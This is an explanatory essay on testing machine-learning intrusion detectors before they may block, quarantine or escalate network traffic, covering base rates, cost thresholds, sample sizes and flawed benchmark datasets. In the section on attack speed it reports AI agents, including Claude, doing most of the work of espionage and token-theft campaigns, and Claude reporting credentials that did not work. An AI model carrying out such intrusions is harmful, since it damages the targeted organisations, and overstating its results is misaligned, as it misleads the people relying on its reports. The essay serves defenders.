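# Testing a machine-learning threat detector before it may block, quarantine or escalate network traffic

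## How a detector's score becomes a block, a quarantine or an escalation

Intrusion detection is the practice of monitoring a computer network for signs of attack. Many organisations give this work to a security operations centre, a team of analysts who review alerts and respond to the serious ones. Some of the software that raises those alerts contains a detector, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of network activity is to be malicious. Often the score goes to an analyst, but in some organisations it triggers a response automatically. The system may block traffic, quarantine a machine or account by cutting it off from the rest of the network, or escalate the case to a person or another system. The evidence that should be required before a detector may trigger one of these control actions depends on which action it is and on the steps between the score and the action.

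Much of the vocabulary comes from the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it, so the 2007 text is still the final version.

### One connection, step by step

Suppose a laptop in a company's accounts department connects to a server outside the company. The connection consists of packets, each with a header that gives the source and destination addresses. A sensor condenses the packets into a flow, which summarizes one network conversation by its endpoints, ports (numbers that indicate which application is in use), duration, packet and byte counts, and timing. Encryption hides the packets' content but leaves most of this summary intact.

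Software then turns the flow into features, the numbers that the model takes as input. Some features, such as bytes sent, come straight from the flow. Others, such as the variance of packet sizes or the number of connections the laptop has opened in the past minute, have to be calculated. Two flows with identical features get identical scores, however different their packets were.

*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neural network produces the score. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise the total loss Σ ℓ(θ, x, y) over example inputs x with known labels y, where ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the label. In use, the trained function f(θ, x) gives one raw number per class, and a final step (usually the softmax function) converts these into values between 0 and 1 that add up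 to 1. The laptop's flow might score 0.97 malicious and 0.03 benign. The softmax step does not guarantee that 0.97 is an accurate probability, meaning that 97 out of 100 flows with that score are malicious.

The system then compares the flow's score with a threshold set by administrators. If the threshold is 0.9, the system flags a flow that scores above 0.9. Scoring and flagging do not affect the traffic. A response rule determines what happens after a flow is flagged. It might block the outside server's address for an hour if the flow came from a laptop, but only open a ticket if it came from the payroll server.

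Administrators choose the threshold and the response rule, which are separate from the model. A score of 0.97 can lead to a ticket at one company and a disconnected machine at another, so testing only the score doesn't test the block. A complete flow record exists only after the connection ends, so a detector that waits for it can stop only later connections. To interrupt the current connection, the detector has to score the first few packets, which provide less evidence.

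### Passive and inline placement

A passive sensor receives a copy of the traffic, for example from a tap on the cable. An inline sensor sits in the traffic's path, as a firewall does, so traffic must pass through it to reach its destination. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* advises organisations that want to prevent attacks to place sensors inline, because a passive sensor cannot reliably stop traffic. An overloaded passive sensor drops packets from its copy and may miss an attack, but an inline sensor that drops packets disrupts the network itself.

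A passive sensor can still get traffic blocked by sending its result to a firewall or router. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. A monitoring tool raised the alerts, and from 2020 a separate mechanism, the Black Hole Router, automatically blocked the addresses behind some of them. The decision to grant a detector authority should therefore depend on whether its score can reach a device that enforces it.

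### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and triage agents

A supervised classifier learns from activity already labelled benign or malicious. Its score reflects how closely new activity resembles the labelled attacks, and any errors or ambiguity in the labels carry over into the score.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It builds a profile of normal activity over a training period of days or weeks and scores new activity by its distance from that profile. This can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but a high score means that activity is unusual, which is only indirect evidence that it is malicious. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* gives the example of a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it will probably trigger an alert the next time it runs. A profile that updates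 itself can also lead to missed attacks, because an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough can make it part of the profile.

A language-model triage agent starts from an alert that another detector has raised, searches the logs for context, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. It can give written reasons for its decision, but it may have no numerical threshold to adjust. Dismissal is the riskier decision because a closed alert may get no further review.

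*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Much of the problem came from searches for surrounding activity that returned no records. In those cases, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The team's own design, in which one agent challenges each proposed decision and another makes the final decision, missed 3.1%. That is a big improvement, but the team tested the design on the same alerts that had exposed the other approaches' failures, and two web-server rules account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. I would want to see the improvement hold on other kinds of attack.

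### Counting the errors

A malicious item that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes is a false negative (FN). A benign item that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious items that the detector flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that it flags.
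- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are malicious.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), the share of all live traffic that is malicious.

Lowering the threshold usually raises both recall and the false-positive rate. Many organisations accept extra false positives to miss fewer attacks. That is sensible when a false positive takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, but much less so when it disconnects a customer.

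The running example is a company network that carries 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Precision also depends on the base rate, so when attacks are this rare, it can be very low despite the high recall and low false-positive rate.

Before counting a detector's errors, testers need to decide whether to include benign triggers. These are alerts where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity has a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues attributed 48.91% of the centre's alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 to benign triggers, 27.37% to failed attack attempts and 0.01% to successful attacks. The rest had no clear cause. Analysts have good reason to distinguish a benign trigger from a false positive, since the rule worked as written. For a control action, though, a benign trigger should count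 as a false positive, because the block still falls on legitimate activity.

An error rate per alert can also be very different from an error rate per flow. The centre's monitoring tool combined many scans from one address into a single alert, and when the researchers traced the individual targets, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. Neither rate gives the number of people affected.

### What a wrong action costs

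| Control action | Who a mistake harms | How fast the harm spreads | How far it is reversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block | People at either end of the connection, and anyone who shares a blocked address | Immediately, and to every later connection that matches the rule | Lifting the block is quick, but missed orders or calls may be gone for good |
| Quarantine | Users of the machine or account, and of every service that depends on it | Within minutes for a busy server, often no further than one person for a laptop | Reconnection is usually simple, but recovering interrupted work may not be |
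| Escalate | Analysts, and later the victims of any real attack stuck in the queue | Slowly, as the queue grows | Closing the alert is easy, but the analyst's time is gone |

Blocks vary a lot in scope. A system can end one connection, refuse everything from an address, or cut off all access to the machine under attack, which also shuts out that machine's legitimate users. At the supercomputing centre, the automatic mechanism handled 6.47 million alerts, 44.9% of the total in that period. Subtracting the attack attempts that Yang and colleagues identified leaves about 2.5 million benign triggers, or 39% of the blocked alerts. This count doesn't measure harm, since blocking a security vendor's routine scan may harm nobody. Still, the share is high for a mechanism that the centre had designed to be conservative. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented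 scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking.

The main argument for automatic quarantine is speed. In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the centre's database servers through an account with no password. The attacker connected at 03:42, and the first alert came at 03:44, when the server began scanning outside machines. The Black Hole Router blocked the attacker's scan of other internal hosts, but the compromised server stayed online until an analyst cut it off at 07:11. In the meantime the attacker used it to scan 110 subnets and to guess passwords over 5,164 connections. Isolating the server at the first alert would have prevented nearly all of this. However, the same rule might also isolate a healthy monitoring server that routinely contacts hundreds of machines in quick succession, and we can't estimate how often that would happen from a single successful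 attack.

Escalation takes up analysts' attention, though it seems safe because a person still decides. After automatic blocking, the centre still had about 13,764 alerts a day for a team of nine, or roughly 1,500 each even if all nine worked every day. Escalation is also only as fast as staffing allows. More of the centre's attacks began outside working hours than within them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

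Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, describe alert volumes that still exceed what analysts can review. They recommend ranking alerts by risk so that analysts can work down the list until their time runs out. They argue that a fixed threshold will usually send too many alerts or too few. Across eight datasets, their ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, where AUROC is the chance that a random true alert is ranked above a random false one. Sorting by severity averaged 0.72, and random order would score 0.5. Ranking suits escalation because analysts can stop partway down a queue. Blocking still needs a threshold because the system has to either act on a connection or let it through.

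### What a gate is

A gate is a set of tests, with pass marks fixed beforehand, that a system must pass before it may take a named control action without prior approval. Every gate needs four parts: the test, the pass mark, the authority granted and the expiry. In the running example, the test might use four weeks of the company's own traffic, with the system recording what it would have blocked. The pass mark would be a maximum number of wrongly blocked flows per day and a minimum recall. The system might then have authority to block outside addresses for up to an hour when the flagged flow comes from an office laptop, but no authority over servers. That authority might expire after 90 days, or sooner if the company changes the model. These numbers are only illustrations.

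A benchmark score supplies at most the first part. The triage design from Tsegai and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.958, which combines precision and recall. That score is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't establish whether an agent may close alerts unsupervised in a particular company. F1 also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, whereas *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) points out that a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation are not equally harmful.

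Live monitoring measures a detector that already has authority to act on traffic. It can reveal that the organisation should withdraw that authority, but by then someone may have lost a connection. Under case-by-case approval, a person keeps the authority and judges each action on its details. A gate approves a class of future actions in advance, so it needs a limited scope and an end date.

### The analyst who accepts everything

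A detector may control no device and only recommend actions, such as isolating a server, to an analyst. If the analyst has accepted every recommendation, a person has formally approved every isolation, so the definition seems to require no gate.

An organisation can check whether an analyst independently judges the detector's recommendations by measuring how often the analyst rejects unsound ones. To do this, it can add recommendations it knows to be wrong, in an exercise where accepting them disconnects nothing. If the analyst accepts those too, the detector's score is determining the outcome in practice, rather than the analyst's judgement. A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show this, because the recommendations may all have been sound.

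The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task. People were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correction took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes toward AI. Annotation isn't security work, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but overloaded analysts have little room for extra effort. An analyst who handles 1,500 alerts in an eight-hour day has about 19 seconds for each. Analysts can also hand over authority to a system gradually. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that as an assistant named CyberAlly proved accurate, trust grew until analysts intervened only when necessary. The assistant's record may well have justified that, but growing trust doesn't show that a system has met a set standard for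 acting with less oversight.

An advisory detector should have to pass the gate for isolating servers, just as it would if there were no analyst, unless the organisation can show that its analyst catches bad recommendations. To make the analyst's review more independent, the organisation can require a decision before the analyst sees the detector's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that found people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they work this way. This takes longer, but an instant approval probably involved little checking. A model that reviews its own work is a poor substitute for the analyst. In the study by Tsegai and colleagues, one self-reviewing approach corrected 16 wrong decisions and turned 79 correct ones into errors.

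## How many errors an automatic block can be allowed

The test a detector must pass before it may block traffic needs to limit how often it blocks legitimate flows, and a false-positive rate that sounds low can be far too high. On an average day, the detector in the running example flags 95 of the 100 malicious flows and 0.1% of the 9,999,900 benign ones, or about 10,000. Its precision is therefore 95 / 10,095, or about 0.9%. Blocking every flagged flow would produce about 105 wrong blocks for each correct one.

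### The base-rate argument

Many people would expect this detector's flags to be right nearly every time, since it flags only one benign flow in 1,000. That expectation is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which means judging a positive result by the test's error rate while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to network security. If I stands for a malicious item and A for a flag, Bayes' theorem gives:

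P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

P(I | A) is precision, P(I) is the base rate, P(A | I) is recall and P(A | not I) is the false-positive rate. In the running example the base rate is 0.00001, so malicious traffic adds less than 0.00001 to the denominator, while benign traffic adds about 0.001. Better recall therefore hardly raises precision. A detector that caught all 100 malicious flows would have a precision of only 1%.

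Axelsson imagined a small site that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. In the published results he checked, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement, though a few came close to meeting it. He concluded that organisations should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect. By that measure, the running example's detector produces 100 false alarms for every malicious flow on the network.

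Axelsson assumed his traffic figures, and the detectors he reviewed are now very old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. Later researchers ran into the same problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for spotting attackers who misuse legitimate system commands. The model produced far more false positives than the team expected, which they later traced to the base rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argued that the field still had no clear idea of what a "low" false-alarm rate was. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still gives the base rate as a reason many detection systems are unusable in practice.

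The same calculation can also give the false-positive rate needed for a target precision. If 99% of blocks must be correct and the detector catches 95 malicious flows a day, it can wrongly flag at most 95 / 99 = 0.96 benign flows a day. Dividing that by the 9,999,900 benign flows a day gives a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10.4 million. Recall is 95% throughout the table.

| False-positive rate | Benign flows flagged per day | Precision |
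| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 10.4 million | 0.96 | 99% |

Precision can get closer to 99% if the threshold is raised, which lowers recall, or if the detector acts only on traffic where attacks are more common. If one in 100 connections to a list of suspicious addresses were malicious, the original detector's precision on those connections would be about 91%, assuming its error rates stayed the same. But the detector could then act only on attacks that use those addresses.

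A company could also require two detectors to agree. If the second had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 90 malicious and 10 benign flows a day, for a precision of 90%. Independence is a strong assumption, because if one detector wrongly flags an unusual backup job, the other may well do the same.

### When acting is worth the risk

The precision that a control action needs depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a flow is malicious, C_FP the cost of a wrongful action and C_FN the cost of a missed attack. If the system acts, it expects to lose (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, it expects to lose p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

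p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, so it can be well below 50%. In Elkan's example, a bank sensibly refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. By the same rule, 99% precision is the break-even point only if a wrongful action costs 99 times as much as a missed attack, a ratio few companies could defend for a one-hour block.

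The rule assumes that p is a true probability, which a raw score may not be, and that it holds for live traffic. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when only the base rate changes. The correction multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign flows gives a flow a 97% probability of being malicious, which is odds of about 32 to 1. On a network where one flow in 100,000 is malicious, the corrected odds are about 32 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.03%.

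It also assumes that acting prevents the loss and that a correct action costs nothing. These assumptions are more plausible for a temporary block than for isolating an important server. The dollar figures in the two cases below are illustrative.

Suppose wrongly blocking an outside address for one hour costs $5, because someone has to try again later, and missing an attack costs $5,000. The precision threshold for blocking is then 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%. The original detector's precision of 0.9% exceeds this, so blocking would seem to be worth it even with 10,000 wrong blocks a day.

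That conclusion depends on counting each malicious flow as a separate attack. If the 100 malicious flows belong to two attacks that cost $5,000 each, a missed flow costs $100 on average. The required precision then rises to 5 / 105, or 4.8%, which the detector doesn't reach. It would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,300. Axelsson called this the unit-of-analysis problem and avoided it by treating every ten log records as one event. Testers have to choose the unit of analysis before they set the required precision.

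Even at 4.8% precision, blocking flows that barely cross the score threshold may do more harm than good. Precision is an average over everything the detector flags, and these flows are usually less likely than average to be malicious.

Suppose isolating a hospital's records server costs $300,000 in cancelled appointments and slower care, and a missed attack costs $1 million. The simple rule gives a threshold of 300,000 / 1,300,000, or 23%. This is too low, because the hospital also incurs the $300,000 cost when the attack is real.

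Elkan found a similar accounting error in a well-known set of German loan data. Its cost table charged the bank for turning away a good customer but not for turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. The general rule avoids the error by subtracting the costs of correct decisions. Here C_TP is the cost of acting on a real attack and C_TN the cost of leaving benign traffic alone:

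p > (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

If isolation stops the attack completely, C_TP is the $300,000 cost of the outage and the threshold is 30%. If the attacker has already copied some of the data and isolation averts only half of the $1 million loss, C_TP rises to $800,000 and the threshold to 60%. If isolation averts $300,000 or less, the hospital should never isolate the server, however high the detector's confidence score.

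Even the general rule minimises only the average harm, so it gives no extra weight to a rare disaster, such as a doctor being unable to see a patient's allergies during an outage. It also adds up harm to different people. The company gains when a block stops an attack, but a wrong block may harm a customer. An organisation can reasonably set a stricter pass mark than the rule gives, or add a daily cap on wrong actions.

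### How much testing a pass mark demands

A strict pass mark needs a large test, because an error that happens once in 10 million flows will probably not appear in a sample of 100,000. Suppose the true false-positive rate is r and the testers run n independent benign flows through the detector. The chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − r)^n. The largest r that would still give a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − r) is close to −r for small r, the bound is:

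r ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, zero errors in n independent trials give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. A test on 100,000 benign flows with no errors therefore can't rule out a rate of 1 in 33,000, or 300 wrong flags a day on the company's network. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the limit of 1 in 10.4 million, the company needs to test about 31 million benign flows without an error.

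That is only about three days of the company's traffic. Only flows that the detector flags can be false positives, so someone has to investigate each of those properly, but nobody has to label all 31 million flows by hand. Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Likewise, a lack of complaints about wrong blocks is weak evidence if users didn't know that the detector was responsible, or if the test never blocked anything.

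A zero-error test is also hard to pass. A detector with an error rate exactly at the limit would make an average of three errors in 31 million flows and have only a 5% chance of making none. A detector ten times better would still fail about a quarter of the time. To allow for some bad luck, the company can accept up to one error in a test of 49 million flows, or up to two in a test of 66 million, and still support the same bound on the error rate. It has to choose the number of allowed errors before testing. If the vendor can repeat the zero-error test on fresh traffic until one run has no errors, a detector exactly at the limit has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

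Recall needs its own test, which is limited by how few attacks are available. By the same rule, catching all of 60 independent attacks supports a recall of at least 95%. Three days of traffic would contain about 300 malicious flows, but if those came from six attacks, they would be much weaker evidence than 300 separate attacks.

### Why 31 million flows may not be enough

Benign flows are not independent either. A backup job may open 10,000 nearly identical connections in one night. The detector will probably flag all of them or none, so testers learn little more from them than from one connection.

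Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for this. If the flows come in groups of m and the correlation within each group is ρ, the effective sample size is:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of 100 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so 31 million flows provide as much evidence as about 614,000 independent ones. The upper bound on errors rises from one a day to nearly 50. Testers rarely know ρ in advance and can't measure it well for errors this rare, so the correction is better for showing the size of the problem than for setting a pass mark.

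Counting machine-days instead of flows is more cautious. If the company has 5,000 machines and tests for 28 days, it has 140,000 machine-days. If the detector wrongly flags no machines during the test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one wrongly flagged machine every nine days across the company. This rate is also easier for managers to understand than a rate per flow. Machine-days are still not fully independent, since a software update can change the traffic of every laptop at once. The length of the test matters for the same reason, since three busy days can supply 31 million flows without including a month-end payroll run.

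### The argument that attacks are too fast for people

Requirements like these can seem beside the point if an attacker can finish before an analyst has opened the alert. The case for automatic action on grounds of speed has four premises:

1. Attackers can do serious damage within minutes or a few hours of the first alert.
2. People cannot approve a response in that time.
3. An automatic action at the first alert would prevent much of the damage.
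4. The damage prevented outweighs the harm from wrong actions.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on attack speed. It describes a campaign against roughly 30 organisations by a group that the company linked to the Chinese state. The attackers broke into a handful of them. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and at its peak it made several requests a second.

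The attacks took much longer than one might expect from the request rate. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the internal network. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

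Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One criminal group used a stolen developer token, a credential that lets software log in, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic sees only attacks that involve its own models and selected these cases because they were notable, so they show what is possible rather than what is typical.

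Government agencies describe the same trend but give fewer measurements. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for vulnerabilities from weeks to minutes. Much of that work happens before a break-in, so the speedup mainly leaves defenders less time to fix weaknesses. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* deals more directly with the time after a break-in, advising organisations to respond to stolen credentials within minutes rather than hours, using tools such as automated password resets and account lockouts.

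The evidence supports the first premise on a timescale of hours, and less firmly on a timescale of minutes. The second premise, that people are too slow, depends mostly on staffing. In the overnight attack on the supercomputing centre described earlier, the analyst responded nearly three and a half hours after the first alert, which is longer than the criminal group needed to take over a cloud system. The human operators in the espionage campaign took 2 to 20 minutes to review Claude's findings and approve the next step, and an analyst on duty might respond about as quickly. The second premise is therefore strongest for organisations that have nobody on duty at night, or so many alerts that the important one waits in a queue.

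Whether the third premise holds depends on how the attacker gets in. Someone with a stolen token may look like an ordinary developer, and the detector may not flag the traffic until the theft is under way. Blocking one address also leaves the token valid. The account lockout that Singapore recommends would handle this better than a network block.

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument, because faster attacks do not make the detector more precise. About 0.9% of the original detector's alerts are correct, whether an attack takes three minutes or three days. Faster attacks do increase the cost of waiting, and the cost rule should include that. But when the alternative is a prompt human decision, C_FN should include only the damage done during the wait. Suppose a wrongful isolation costs $10,000 and an unchecked attack costs $1 million. If nobody will look until morning and the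 attack will be over by then, the threshold is about 1%. If an analyst can decide correctly within 15 minutes, and the attacker does $20,000 of damage in that time, the threshold is 33%.

*Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), which New Zealand's NCSC wrote with its counterparts in Australia, Canada and the UK, also does not go as far as the argument's conclusion. It accepts that attackers are using AI to gain speed and scale but still calls human oversight essential.

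### Holding a connection while someone checks

A short, reversible action may buy enough time for a person to decide. The system could hold a suspicious connection for 15 minutes and release it unless an analyst extends the hold. If an attack needs hours to reach its goal, that delay may do the company little harm. This is an inference from Anthropic's timings, not the result of a test against real attackers. An automated attacker might try again from another address. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, and a hold may not stop such a group for long.

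The number of holds must also be small enough for an analyst to review. The original detector would create about 10,095 holds a day, which at two minutes each would take 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be about 195 holds a day, or six and a half hours of work. One analyst could barely review that many in a shift, and only if they arrived evenly through it. That rate is roughly 100 times the maximum allowed for 99% precision, and a test on about 300,000 independent benign flows with no false positives would support it. The company would still need someone to review holds at night, or a rule for what happens when a hold expires without a decision.

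## Whether the test data represent the live network

The error bounds in the previous section hold only if the test flows resemble the traffic the detector will act on. Detectors often score 99% or more on public datasets, but such a score from a vendor is weak evidence that its product is ready to block, because many of these datasets contain wrong labels, repeated records or accidental clues that make attacks far easier to spot than on a working network.

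Most public intrusion datasets come from testbeds, small networks where researchers script ordinary activity on some machines, launch attacks from others and record the result. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for this: releasing real traffic exposes private information, and it is very hard to establish which real flows are malicious. A testbed avoids both problems, but its benign traffic contains only the behaviour that someone thought to script. It leaves out machines such as a forgotten server that copies files at 3 a.m., which an automatic block is likely to hit by mistake.

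### Wrong labels

CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is one of the most widely used of these datasets. It has more than 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 attack. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen checked the dataset against the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the tool that turned the packets into flows.

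They found that CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first closing signal, although a connection normally closes only after both sides have sent one. The leftover packets became a second flow with the same label, and these fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labelling was also crude, because any flow between an attacker and a victim during a set time window counted as an attack, even if the attacker had sent nothing. In the botnet class, two out of three connection attempts had been refused.

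Engelen and his co-authors rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows and compared a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the old and new versions of the data. Its overall accuracy was 99% on both. On the original data, however, it missed 55% of the botnet flows, and its F1 score for that class was 0.60. With the corrected labels, the F1 score rose to 0.99. The original model had partly learned to recognise refused connections instead of botnet traffic, which was not visible in the overall score because benign flows dominate it.

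These results are now out of date, and researchers have since published corrected data. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the review to the dataset's 2018 successor. However, *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the repaired CICFlowMeter handles long connections differently from standard flow meters, so the same backup can produce different features in the dataset and on a company's network. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) adds that HIKARI2021, a newer dataset, also has features that harm the models trained on it, despite being built with a different flow tool.

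### Shortcuts

A near-perfect score on corrected data can still come from a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which many attacks come from one part of the network, so a model can score well by learning a range of addresses.

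Flood and his co-authors looked for such problems in seven popular datasets, covering more than 65 types of attack. They grouped similar flows and inspected examples from each group in the raw traffic. In UNSW-NB15, two features, the protocol and the time to live (TTL), separated benign from malicious flows with 98% accuracy. TTL is a counter that each router lowers by one as it passes a packet on. Both features reflected how the testbed was set up. In CICIDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requested the same web page, so in 97% of those flows the server sent back about 11,595 bytes, a value that no benign flow had. A random forest using three simple features matched the 99.7% accuracy of LUCID, a neural network designed for these attacks. LUCID may still be better on real traffic, but we can't tell from its results on this dataset.

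The same team retested CADE, a system for detecting attack types absent from its training data. In the 2018 dataset, each attack occurred within a narrow period, and CADE's inputs included the time of each flow. The table lists CADE's F1 scores with each attack in turn left out of the training data.

| Unfamiliar attack | Original data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
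| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

CADE's scores collapsed for two of the three attacks when it could no longer use the time. Correcting the data then restored the scores for one of those attacks, so CADE's reliance on the time had hidden bad data as well as a weak detector. For password guessing, CADE seems to have relied almost entirely on the time.

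Comparing a detector with a very simple rule can show that a test is too easy. Arp and colleagues took a 119-minute recording of a simulated infection by Mirai, a botnet of hijacked household devices, and compared Kitsune, a detector built from neural networks, with a rule that flagged any ten-second window whose packet count fell outside the normal range. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack generated an extremely high volume of traffic, and all the benign activity appeared to stop when it began. A company can run the same kind of check on a vendor's test. If counting packets works about as well as the product, the test provides little evidence of the product's quality. Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every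 paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly.

Another approach is to examine how the model makes its decisions. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee, which uses a trained model and its training data to produce a small decision tree that closely imitates the model. A person can then read the tree and judge whether its main rules make sense. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes researchers using Trustee on detectors trained at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The trees relied on TTL because nearly all the machines generating benign traffic were the same distance from the recording point. The researchers changed how they collected the data, retrained the detectors, found further problems and repeated the process until no obvious shortcut remained. Less obvious shortcuts may have remained, since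 a small tree can leave out a clue that the full model uses.

Recent work has found the same weakness in encrypted-traffic classifiers. Most of these identify the application behind a connection rather than attacks, but they use the same kinds of headers and timings as a detector. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of optional TCP timestamps, which can identify a mobile app in one dataset but become useless when a device randomises or disables them. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) concludes that shortcuts account for much of the performance it examined.

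### Duplicates and random splits

Testers usually divide a dataset with a random split, which assigns each flow by chance to either the training set or the test set. This works poorly for network traffic because a single port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which respond, can create thousands of almost identical flows. A random split puts some of them in each set, so the model is tested on near-copies of its training examples.

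A dataset can contain a very large number of copies. Engelen's corrected version of CICIDS2017 has 159,023 port-scan flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) also started from corrected data, though apparently not exactly the same release. It removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left only 7,695 port-scan flows and about 1.43 million benign flows. That is too few benign flows for the strictest gate in the running example. By the rule of three, a detector that made no mistakes on them could still have a false-positive rate of 1 in 478,000. On the company's network, that would be about 21 wrong blocks a day, against a limit of about one.

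A random split also trains the model on traffic recorded later than some of the test data. If an attack ran from Monday to Friday, the model may be trained on Friday's flows and tested on Tuesday's. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) trained traffic classifiers on one week, tested them on the following three weeks, and found that random splits had raised the results by at least 3.5%. *SEROA* (2026) found a larger gap with three encrypted-traffic classifiers, ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba. Their average F1 score across classes exceeded 90% on a random split but fell to roughly 75% when the test data came later than the training data. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that material shared between the training and test data affected existing methods' results on three public datasets.

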